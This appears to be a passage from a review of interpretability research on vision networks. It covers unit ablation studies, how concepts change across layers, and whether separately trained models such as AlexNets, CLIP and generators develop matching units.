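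For example, the method can detect a consistent response to ships' masts even if nobody has outlined masts in the test images. Channels scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.37 for features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the same kind of network. In a separate measure of interpretability, 38 volunteers also rated the learned features as much easier to interpret than channels.

The channels came from a B-cos network, a design that lets researchers trace activations exactly to pixels, so the 0.09 figure does not describe standard networks. As with Pach and colleagues' score, some of the gap may also arise because channels respond a little to almost every image, while each learned feature is active for only a few. The volunteers' ratings are therefore important additional evidence. Neither result shows that any particular label is right, since a unit can respond consistently to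 something its label describes badly.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Even a label that describes a unit's responses perfectly leaves open whether the network uses them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They define class selectivity as

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

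where μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all other classes. A unit with an average of 6 for ambulances and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A score of 1 means that only one class activates it.

One study set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in that network and only 0.10 in a simple network for handwritten digits.

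Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation lowered selectivity but increased the information each channel carried about several classes. This fits the earlier finding that batch normalisation removed many of AlexNet's concept detectors without harming accuracy. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through them might be misleading.

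Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, but most labels name something else. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity may be low even if it responds only to wheels. They point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. They also compared units only by their effect on overall performance, which can hide serious damage to a few classes.

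### Damage to particular classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but recorded accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

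The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing the bed unit lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, so the changes across all classes total a loss of roughly 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those. A few classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets some of the losses in other classes.

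For the same reason, removing a unit that makes every class a little worse can reduce overall accuracy more than removing one that ruins a single class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing the more selective units in this AlexNet tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to do more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing units with a high IoU with a concept also tended to do more damage to one class, but this association was weaker, perhaps because parts such as wheels help the network recognise many classes.

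For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst of 365 changes in class accuracy will often be fairly large even if the changes are random, so the match between units and classes is better evidence. The researchers report that the classes damaged most generally fitted the images that activated the unit. Removing the waterfall unit, for example, also lowered accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring".

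Removing several units had larger effects. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by over 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. However, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that only some units matter just to particular classes, while others matter to most classes or to none.

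### Removing snow, mountains, houses and trees

Bau and colleagues made more use of labels in their 2020 experiments. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier and measured how well it could tell each type of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

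| Units removed, of 512 | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts depended on 20 units, which were nearly sufficient on their own. Other scenes showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on different images, so the ranking was not simply fitted to chance features of the test set.

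They also found that units important to many scenes matched concepts best, while those important to one scene or none matched them less well, which is another reason not to judge concept detectors by class selectivity. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly until the network classified it as a bedroom. The labels helped to explain this mistake, as they had helped to explain correct answers. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such objects.

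However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and only then looked at their labels. The experiment shows that important units often have plausible labels, but not that a unit's label reliably predicts what removing the unit will do.

### Switching units off and on in an image generator

The same researchers reversed this order with a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with trees, then switched off the top 20. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53% across 10,000 generated pictures. Other objects stayed much the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

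The researchers also switched units on. When they set the 20 units that best matched doors to high values at a chosen place, the network often drew a door there, in a size and style that suited the building. It drew doors especially readily where there had been a window, and hardly ever in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore help produce doors, but the rest of the network determines whether one appears.

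These experiments test labels more directly than the ski resort experiment, because the label determined which units to change and which object should change in the picture. But they tested groups of 20 units, and almost half of the tree area remained. In a similar network for kitchens, some pictures had large windows even though a unit labelled for windows was inactive. Units in a generator also help to draw objects rather than detect them, so the results do not apply directly to classifiers.

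### Labels that could turn out to be wrong

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that explanations should not just look convincing. As Zimmermann and colleagues summarise it, researchers also need to test hypotheses that could prove false. "This neuron detects snowy mountains" is not yet such a hypothesis, because it doesn't specify how often the neuron may respond to other things or what should happen if the neuron is removed.

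Later research on responses largely meets this demand. Sen Sarma and colleagues set a threshold, and half of their neurons failed it. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study could have performed at chance, and they nearly did in the harder task with generated images. But many criteria are still too easy to satisfy, as Oikarinen and colleagues showed for most of the measures in use.

Research on whether labels match what units do has made less progress. In the scene classifiers, researchers removed a unit and compared its theme with the classes this damaged, which leaves room for generous interpretation. Houses and trees seem relevant to ski resorts, but people or sky would have seemed relevant too. Cao and colleagues' experiment with bees and petals tested labels more directly, but for groups of units. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their network so that the contributions of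 its features add up exactly to each class score. Removing the largest contributors lowered accuracy faster than removing the features that other methods ranked highest. The names of those features still came from CLIP-Dissect, and in their main example the researchers picked the best of its top three suggestions for each feature.

A stricter test would use each unit's label to predict, before the unit is removed, which classes will lose accuracy. It would cover every labelled unit in a layer, including those with doubtful labels, and compare the drop in accuracy for the predicted classes with the drop for all the others. The label "wheel" would fail if removing the unit reduced accuracy on dog breeds as much as on buses.

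## Whether concepts stay the same across layers

Suppose channel 37 in one layer of a network responds to wheels. In a plain convolutional network such as AlexNet or VGG-16, we can infer nothing from this about channel 37 in the next layer. Each filter there combines all the channels below it, and the numbering is arbitrary because the channels can be reordered without changing the network's output. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input channel by channel. If a block adds nothing to channel 37, that channel has the same content after the block as before it.

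Persistence across layers can mean three things. Units at different depths might respond to the same kinds of concept, such as colours or objects. One concept might be present at several depths, even if different units respond to it. Or a single channel might keep its concept from block to block. Each needs separate evidence, since a network could have wheel detectors in five successive layers, each in a differently numbered channel.

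### Kinds of concept at each depth

In 2017, Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the last. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown of the units for which online workers had accepted human-written descriptions.

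| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Simple concepts become rarer in the later layers but don't disappear. Colours fall from 63% of the interpretable units in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The share of objects rises most between conv2 and conv3, from 17% to 44%.

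These human descriptions reduce a bias in the automatic counts. Broden's word list has 584 objects and 468 scenes, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Since Network Dissection usually counts distinct concepts, a layer of only perfect colour and texture detectors could score no higher than 58. The list also lacks words for many early patterns, such as lines at a particular angle. The count therefore rises with depth partly because the list has more labels for what later layers detect. Human descriptions may not remove the bias completely, since people also find objects easier to name than patterns.

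Bau and colleagues (2020) compared layers near the end of the VGG-16 scene network. The units of conv5_1 matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. In conv5_3, two layers later, the number of objects had nearly doubled to 51, but the counts for the simpler concepts had changed little. Objects and parts make up 1,787 of the 1,825 concepts on the list used for matching, so it is a poor guide to early layers. But the list was the same for both layers, so its imbalance is less likely to explain the difference between them.

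The order also depends on what a network produces. In the network that generates kitchens, the number of matched concepts peaked in the middle, because its last layers produce pixels rather than class scores.

Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used ImageNet's classes instead of Broden. For each neuron in VGG-16, Sadeghi counted the classes among the 100 images that activated it most. Neurons that favoured a few classes became more common with depth, consistent with the rise of class information in gate vectors. But this measure is also biased, because a neuron that detects one kind of curve responds to images from many classes and so would seem to respond to many concepts.

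Dorszewski and colleagues found a similar progression in vision transformers and a ResNet-50, from colours through textures and materials to objects. The models differed in the middle layers, where the ResNet-50 had more textures and patterns and the transformers had more objects and natural elements. The images that most strongly activated the transformers' neurons also became more visually complex with depth, as rated by a separate network that needs no concept labels. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a progression from colours to objects to whole scenes in sparse autoencoder features from a CLIP transformer, and illustrates it with examples rather than counts.

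### One concept at several depths

A layer dominated by textures could still contain information about mammals. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, looked for such broad concepts in several layers of VGG-19, which had learned only ImageNet's specific categories, such as "husky" and "Persian cat". They took the broader concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that a husky is also a canine, a mammal and an animal. Their method has three steps, which it repeats for each layer:

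1. For images that contain the concept, calculate how strongly each position in the layer's activation maps affects the network's output for that concept. Keep the positions that score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations at these positions from those for other concepts and for the background.
3. Measure how much each neuron changes the classifier's output when it joins random groups of other neurons. The ten neurons with the highest scores are the ones "responsible" for the concept.

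The scores in the third step are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among the members of a team. A neuron can get credit even if it is useful only in combination with others.

The researchers measured the quality of each classifier by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if the classifier finds most mammals and rarely mistakes other things for them. For "mammal", it was 0.04 in the fifth convolutional layer and about 0.8 in the fourteenth. Some of this increase may come from the larger receptive field, because the classifier judges one position at a time. The formula for receptive fields shows that a position covers 24 by 24 pixels of the image in the fifth layer and 188 by 188 in the fourteenth. A patch 24 pixels wide rarely shows enough to tell a mammal from a bird, even if the layer represents fur well.

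HINT finds the neurons responsible for a concept separately in each layer, so it does not link a neuron in one layer to a neuron in another. A neuron it finds for one concept may also contribute to others. In the fourteenth layer, the neuron that contributed most to "mammal" also contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate" and "carnivore". Another neuron contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also responded to car wheels.

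Networks also differ in how many neurons share a concept. In one test, Wang, Lee and Qi used an "animal" classifier to locate birds in photographs. In VGG-16, it located 67% of the birds correctly with 10% of a layer's neurons and 65% with 80% of them. In ResNet-50, using more neurons raised the share of birds located correctly from 60% to 80%.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, started at the end of a network and worked backwards. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, each of them a direction rather than a single unit. They then tested how well a linear probe, a simple model trained on one layer's activations, could recover each feature from earlier layers. A feature's complexity is

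K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ

where Iₗ measures how much of the feature the probe recovers from layer l, and n is the number of layers. As a simplified example with four layers, suppose that I is 1 when the probe recovers the feature fully and 0 when it recovers nothing. A feature that is available in all four layers has a complexity of 0, and one that is available only in the last has a complexity of 0.75.

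Features for sky, sea and lines had low complexity, while those for whiskers, insect legs and ears had high complexity. So whether a concept is present at several depths depends on the concept. Curves also had high complexity, although InceptionV1 has curve detectors in an early layer. The networks may differ, or "curve" may refer to different features.

### How concepts in one layer contribute to the next

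A concept may also stop appearing separately because later layers combine it into something larger. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps these connections between concepts in different layers, one class at a time. The method divides 50 images of the class into regions with similar activations, starting at the last layer and subdividing each region at every earlier layer. It then runs each region through the network without its surroundings and groups regions that produce similar activations. The centre of each group counts as a concept, so a concept here is a pattern across a whole layer rather than a single unit.

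To connect concepts in two layers, the method adapts TCAV, using a later layer's activations in place of the network's output. It finds a direction for the earlier concept, then checks, for each region showing the later concept, whether a small step in that direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the connection is the share of regions where this happens. For example, if a step towards "wheel" has this effect for 45 of 50 regions showing "wheel on the road", the weight is 0.9. In VGG-16's map for tow trucks, wheels and asphalt in one layer both contribute to "wheel on the road" in the next.

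Kowal and colleagues mapped the concepts in every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and the transformer MViT for ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at about 20 per class, 30–40% of the way through each network, and fell to about two in the last layer, where they typically separated the object from its background. The branching factor, roughly the number of concepts in a neighbouring layer that each concept connects to, ranged from 5 to 15 and fell to about two near the end.

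These numbers suggest that many concepts merge instead of continuing unchanged. But the numbers depend on how the program groups regions, and finding two concepts for one class does not mean that the whole layer has only two. The program also crops its early-layer regions from later-layer regions, so it will tend to find small things inside larger ones.

The connections have some independent support. In VGG-16 and a vision transformer, concepts with stronger paths to the class output tended to produce higher scores for that class when the network processed only their regions. But a strong connection between "wheel" and "wheel on the road" means that one helps produce the other, not that they are the same concept.

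Mu, Dou and colleagues (*ConceptFlow*, 2025) looked for such transitions between individual filters. They used a three-layer network that separates odd from even handwritten digits and a five-layer one that separates carnivores from herbivores. People had labelled the images using a fixed hierarchy of 21 concepts for digits and 49 for animals.

For each filter, the program generates an image of the pattern it has learned and lays it over an input picture. It then scores how strongly the network relates the result to each concept. If one filter's scores for concept i rise and fall with the next filter's scores for concept j across many pictures, the method infers a transition from i to j. The strength of the transition is

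Tᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σ |ρᵢₜ|

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation and the sum runs over all concepts t in the next filter. If "vertical stroke" has correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 with three concepts there, the transitions have strengths of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

In the digit network, vertical strokes and curves led to cornered shapes, which led to the digit 7. To test whether these transitions mattered, the researchers cut the connections between filters that had them. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, no better than guessing, by the time they had cut 30% of the network's connections. When they cut only connections without transitions, accuracy was still around 60% after they had cut nearly 95% of them. In the animal network, cutting the connections with transitions reduced accuracy from 83.9% to as low as 40%, while other ways of cutting left it at about 60%.

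The connections evidently matter, but correlation does not show which concept produces the other. The most common pathways ran in both directions, for example from strokes to digits and from digits to strokes. Mu and colleagues also excluded transitions from a concept to itself, so ConceptFlow cannot show whether a curve detector in one layer leads to another in the next.

### Whether a channel keeps its concept

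In a residual network, the activation of channel i after block l is typically

zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(zᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + gᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

where z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the activation entering the block and g is what the block adds. Suppose that channel 37 enters a block with an activation of 5 for a wheel. The block can keep this response by adding 0 or erase it by adding −5. It can also give the channel a second concept by adding 5 when the image contains a dog's face.

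Fel, Béthune and colleagues compared how the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features develop through ResNet-50. After the third block, the residual connections, which bypass each block, already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. Information about the complex features built up gradually, both in these connections and in what the blocks added. Residual connections therefore carry some concepts forward. But these features are directions in activation space, so the result does not show that individual channels keep their concepts.

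Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, tested the channels themselves in seven of the network's eight blocks. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates the channel's input to the addition and another that strongly activates what the block adds. The mix ratio compares the channel's final output for these two images:

M = output for the input's image / output for the block's image

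A ratio of 3 means that the channel mainly keeps its old feature, a ratio near 1 means that it responds to both the old feature and the new one, and a ratio near 0 means that the block has overwritten the old feature.

Blocks that shrink the activation maps and double the number of channels mostly overwrote the old features. In these blocks, an extra convolution mixes the input channels before the addition, so an output channel does not correspond to the input channel with the same number. Most other blocks had a mixture of kept, combined and overwritten features. Channels that kept their features tended to have smaller weights in the block, so the block added little to them.

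The last block was an exception, with every channel's ratio below 0.25. This may overstate how much the concepts changed, because some of the generated images suggest that the input and the block had similar features. Relying on generated images is also a weakness, because they can activate a unit in ways that photographs do not.

Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, used photographs instead. In this student project, they followed ten channels of a ResNet-50 through successive blocks and looked at the nine photographs that activated each one most. For channel 1660, one of the nine showed a tandem bicycle in the first block of the last stage, six did in the second, and all nine did in the third. (The clock and cauliflower channel that Hesse and colleagues divided has the same number, but channel numbers do not correspond between separately trained networks.)

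They selected channel 1660 because it was interesting, but chose eight of the ten channels at random. One of these barely changed. Another had no recognisable theme at first and then responded to parallel lines. Between stages, where the number of channels doubles, a feature usually had several counterparts that later diverged. In AlexNet, which has no residual connections, few pairs of units in conv4 and conv5 shared more than one of their top nine photographs. These observations fit the idea that residual connections help channels keep their concepts, but ten channels are too few to show how often this happens.

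A channel can also keep responding to the same pattern but at more sizes. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for channels whose input responds to a small version of a pattern while the block adds a response to a larger version. About 18% of channels in each of two middle blocks met the criteria, including some for cylinders and spotted textures. Disabling these channels disproportionately harmed the network's classification of enlarged images. The effect was small but consistent across degrees of enlargement.

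*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives the clearest example of a concept persisting across many layers. It follows one activation in a residual network that detects opposing central pawns and behaves largely the same way from layer 1 to layer 20. The example illustrates that residual connections make such persistence possible, but it doesn't show how common it is.

There is very little direct evidence for vision transformers. *Vision Transformer Visualization* shows pictures for one filter number across the layers, for a few image patches, but does not measure whether the filter's concept stays the same. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the organisation of neurons in these models as relatively unexplored. It studies neurons inside each block's fully connected network, where neuron 37 in one block has no particular correspondence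 to neuron 37 in the next.

The residual stream's dimensions keep the same numbering from block to block, but concepts have no particular reason to line up with individual dimensions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore uses sparse autoencoders to look for features in the stream at every layer. Outside vision, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that concept directions in transformers' residual streams rotate substantially while the concept is forming, then settle. If the same happens in vision transformers, a concept could persist through many layers even though no single dimension represents it throughout.

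## Whether different models have units for the same concepts

Within a residual network, a channel has at least some connection to the same-numbered channel in the next block. Separately trained networks have no such connection, so the only way to find out whether they have the same units is to compare how the units respond.

The claim that different networks learn the same things has three versions. The weakest is that they have similar numbers of concept detectors, which could be true of two networks that each detect 60 concepts but have none in common. A stronger version is that they represent the same concepts, though one might represent wheels, for example, with a single unit and the other with a combination of forty. The strongest is that their individual units match, so that a unit in one network responds to the same parts of the same images as a unit in the other. Only this version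 would let a researcher label the units of one network and reuse the labels in another.

### Retrained AlexNets

In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested the weakest version of the claim that different models have units for the same concepts. They trained their scene-classifying AlexNet three more times, from different random weights but for the same number of steps. All three networks reached an accuracy of about 50.0%. They also had similar numbers of units that matched a concept, and those units covered similar numbers of distinct concepts.

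Changing the training method, such as by adding batch normalisation, made more difference than changing the starting weights. Training without dropout, which switches off random units, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, although accuracy fell only to 49.2%.

Similar totals do not show that the retrained networks detect the same concepts, or that any of their units respond alike. Bau and colleagues say their result matches earlier observations of "convergent learning", but the study they cite compared individual units and found much less agreement.

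### Matching the units of four AlexNets

In that study, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet from different random weights. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, ranging from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers recorded how each unit responded to ImageNet's validation images. They then calculated the correlation between every unit i in one network and every unit j in the same layer of another:

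rᵢⱼ = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢτⱼ)

where X and Y are the units' activations, μ and ν their averages, and σ and τ their standard deviations. Correlation ignores scale, so two units can match perfectly even if one is always twice as active as the other.

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared that counterpart. The second used every unit exactly once and maximized the total correlation. The results differ when networks devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six face units and the other has five, the second method leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. For most units in the first layer, however, both methods gave the same partner.

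The table shows how many units in one network had no counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Units without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Correlations in conv1 ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best, so some units appear almost unchanged in both networks and others are particular to one. The later layers, where object detectors are most common, had far fewer matches. This makes labels harder to reuse, because the units with the most useful labels are the least likely to have a close counterpart.

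The test may underestimate the agreement in later layers. It compared units only within the same layer, so it would miss a match between a conv4 unit and a conv5 unit. It also used the whole range of activations, so two units that both respond strongly to the clearest wheels could have a low correlation because their weaker responses differ. Using correlation rather than a more general measure seems to matter less. When the researchers used mutual information, which captures any kind of statistical dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

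A unit with no one-to-one match in another network might still correspond to a small group of units there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv2, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as the whole layer did. In conv1, they settled on an average of 4.7 units, with a somewhat larger error than the whole layer gave. The two networks' early layers therefore seem to contain much of the same information, divided differently among small groups of units.

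In conv3 to conv5, even the whole layer predicted the other network's units poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or their method had failed to find a good prediction. Godfrey and colleagues later joined two networks through a connection that mixed channels, with little loss of accuracy, which makes it more likely that deep layers share information too, at least in small networks.

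Li and colleagues also found that the average activations of a layer's units had almost the same distribution in every network. Statistics for a whole layer can therefore match closely across networks even when many of its units have no counterpart, so the similar detector counts in the retrained AlexNets are weak evidence about whether individual units match.

### Rosetta Neurons

The four AlexNets shared an architecture, a task and a set of training images. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared units in eight models that had much less in common. Five of them analyse images:

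- a ResNet-50 trained with class labels
- a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained without labels by a method called DINO
- MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images
- the ResNet-50 version of CLIP

The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images. The search for shared units has six steps:

1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the generators, recording the activation maps of all its channels.
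2. Run these images through one of the other models and record its activation maps.
3. Resize the maps to the same dimensions, then correlate every unit in the generator with every unit in the other model, across all images and positions. The units can come from different layers.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units.
5. Repeat this for the other models, and keep the generator units that have a partner in all of them.
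6. Group matches that respond alike. Two matches belong together if their generator units are also among each other's five closest units within the generator.

The fourth step removes one-sided matches. Suppose the rule were stricter and kept only each unit's closest partner. A generator's unit for round shapes might correlate most with a classifier's wheel unit. If that wheel unit correlates more strongly with the generator's wheel unit, this step would drop its match with the round-shape unit.

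The search typically found about 50 concepts per dataset. For images of tench, a kind of fish, all five analysing models shared units with StyleGAN-XL for the fish, for an angler's head, hand and shirt, and for contours, shading and skin tone. The researchers identified these clusters of units by looking at them, without labelled images.

Fifty concepts is a small number for networks with thousands of channels, but a unit counted only if it had a match in every model. Very different models can clearly have units for the same concepts, even if those concepts are only part of what each model contains.

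The researchers also used the matches to edit images. They adjusted a generator's input until its matched units responded like those of another model given a photograph, which let them transfer a dog's pose to a generated cat. They removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate by aiming for lower activation in one or two matched units. Generated images also showed that one shared unit responded to the colour red rather than to hats.

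But agreement between two models does not guarantee that a label is right. For one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, units in both StyleGAN-XL and a DINO model were active where the tongue would normally be. Both units may have learned to respond to the surroundings of a tongue, in which case they would match each other without reliably detecting tongues. The method also sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated units can count as a match if neither has enough better partners.

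### How matched units change with scale

The 2023 search failed on diffusion models, which normally turn noise into an image over many steps. Three of the same researchers revisited the subject using newer diffusion models that need only one step. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how the number of matched units changes as models grow.

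The comparisons covered neurons in the fully connected part of transformer blocks. Two neurons counted as a pair only if each was the other's closest match across 50,000 generated images. One series of comparisons paired image generators with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Its largest pair of models was a generator with 4 billion parameters and an OpenCLIP model with 4.4 billion. Other series used DINOv2 and Pixio, which learn from images without text.

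The number of matched neurons R followed a power law:

R = c xᵅ

where x is the average number of neurons in the two models and c depends on the models compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to 40% of its previous level. The curves fitted closely, but each series of vision models had only three to five sizes, and the larger comparisons used different families of generators from the smaller ones.

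Language models provide better-controlled figures. Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs of the Pythia model at each of five sizes. The share of neurons with a match fell from 17% (517 of 3,072) in the smallest size to 5% (5,178 of 98,304) in the largest. Greater exposure to text cannot explain this fall, because all sizes were trained on the same amount.

The share also depends on what counts as a match. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared small language models from five training runs. They counted a neuron as shared if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model. At the last checkpoint they studied, 5.7% of neurons qualified. A margin of 0.4 raised this to 11.3%, and a margin of 0.6 reduced it to 2.4%. These percentages may not apply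 to vision models, since de Varda and colleagues suggest that language models rely more on units with mixed responses.

Two controls suggest that Dravid and colleagues' counts did not rise only because larger models have more neurons to choose from. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Nandan and colleagues rotated a trained model's activations, but neither of these controls does. Two layers whose neurons mix the same information differently could still produce some mutual best matches, so it is unclear how many of the vision matches depend on the models having the same axes.

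#### Matched and unmatched neurons move apart

Dravid and colleagues then compared matched and unmatched neurons. They showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each tested neuron, along with the neuron's activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In larger OpenCLIP models, more of the matched neurons and fewer of the unmatched ones passed this test. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

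As a check on its judgement, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the images were the neuron's next-strongest and five came from the bottom half of its range, so the task barely tests moderate responses. A second measure used the whole range of activations to calculate how much a few extreme values dominated. In OpenCLIP, this rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for unmatched ones, so the pattern does not depend only on top images.

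The researchers explain the pattern by superposition, supposing that a network gives its most important features the cleanest neurons. Let s be the strength of a feature in its best neuron, relative to everything else that affects that neuron. If the other influences are unrelated in two models, the correlation between their best neurons for the feature is

r = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

where s and s′ are the values in the two models. If both are 9, the correlation is 0.9. If both are 0.25, it is only 0.2. A neuron dominated by one feature is therefore easy to match, whereas neurons that mix many features tend to mix them differently in each model.

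If the importance of features falls as 1/rᵝ, where r is now a feature's rank, the theory predicts that the number of cleanly separated features is proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. With β = 2, quadrupling the neurons only doubles the number of separated features. The theory accounts for both the falling share and the growing gap in selectivity, but it assumes that models have a common list of features.

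It may also help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in interpretability with model size. A random sample of neurons from a large model would be mostly unmatched, so a small group of increasingly clear neurons would barely affect the average.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also found that units that scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability tended to have better matches in other models. This held in all twelve comparisons between VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

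However, Dravid and colleagues found no clear trend in matched neurons in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its training keeps some statistics of its intermediate layers close to their earlier values, and the researchers suggest that this changes how features are organised in neurons.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Units are a demanding basis for comparison, because two models can represent the same concept through different combinations. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models without using their units at all. They showed each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the activations z from its second-to-last layer. The similarity of images i and j is

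Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It is 1 for images with identical activations and approaches 0 for very different ones. The researchers then approximated each model's table of similarities as

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

Each row of W represents an image, and each of its 50 columns is a dimension. Suppose two pictures of dogs have a similarity of 1 to each other, as do two pictures of cars, while dogs and cars have a similarity of 0. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce all of these similarities, with (1, 1, 0, 0) grouping the dogs and (0, 0, 1, 1) grouping the cars.

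To measure how widely models share each dimension, Mahner and colleagues paired each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's score is its average squared cosine similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the similarity expected by chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model had an identical dimension.

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the calculation on a single model typically gave a score of only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of the realistic maximum. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and ones that hardly appeared elsewhere. The ranking of models by average score was largely the same with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes.

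#### What the shared dimensions represent

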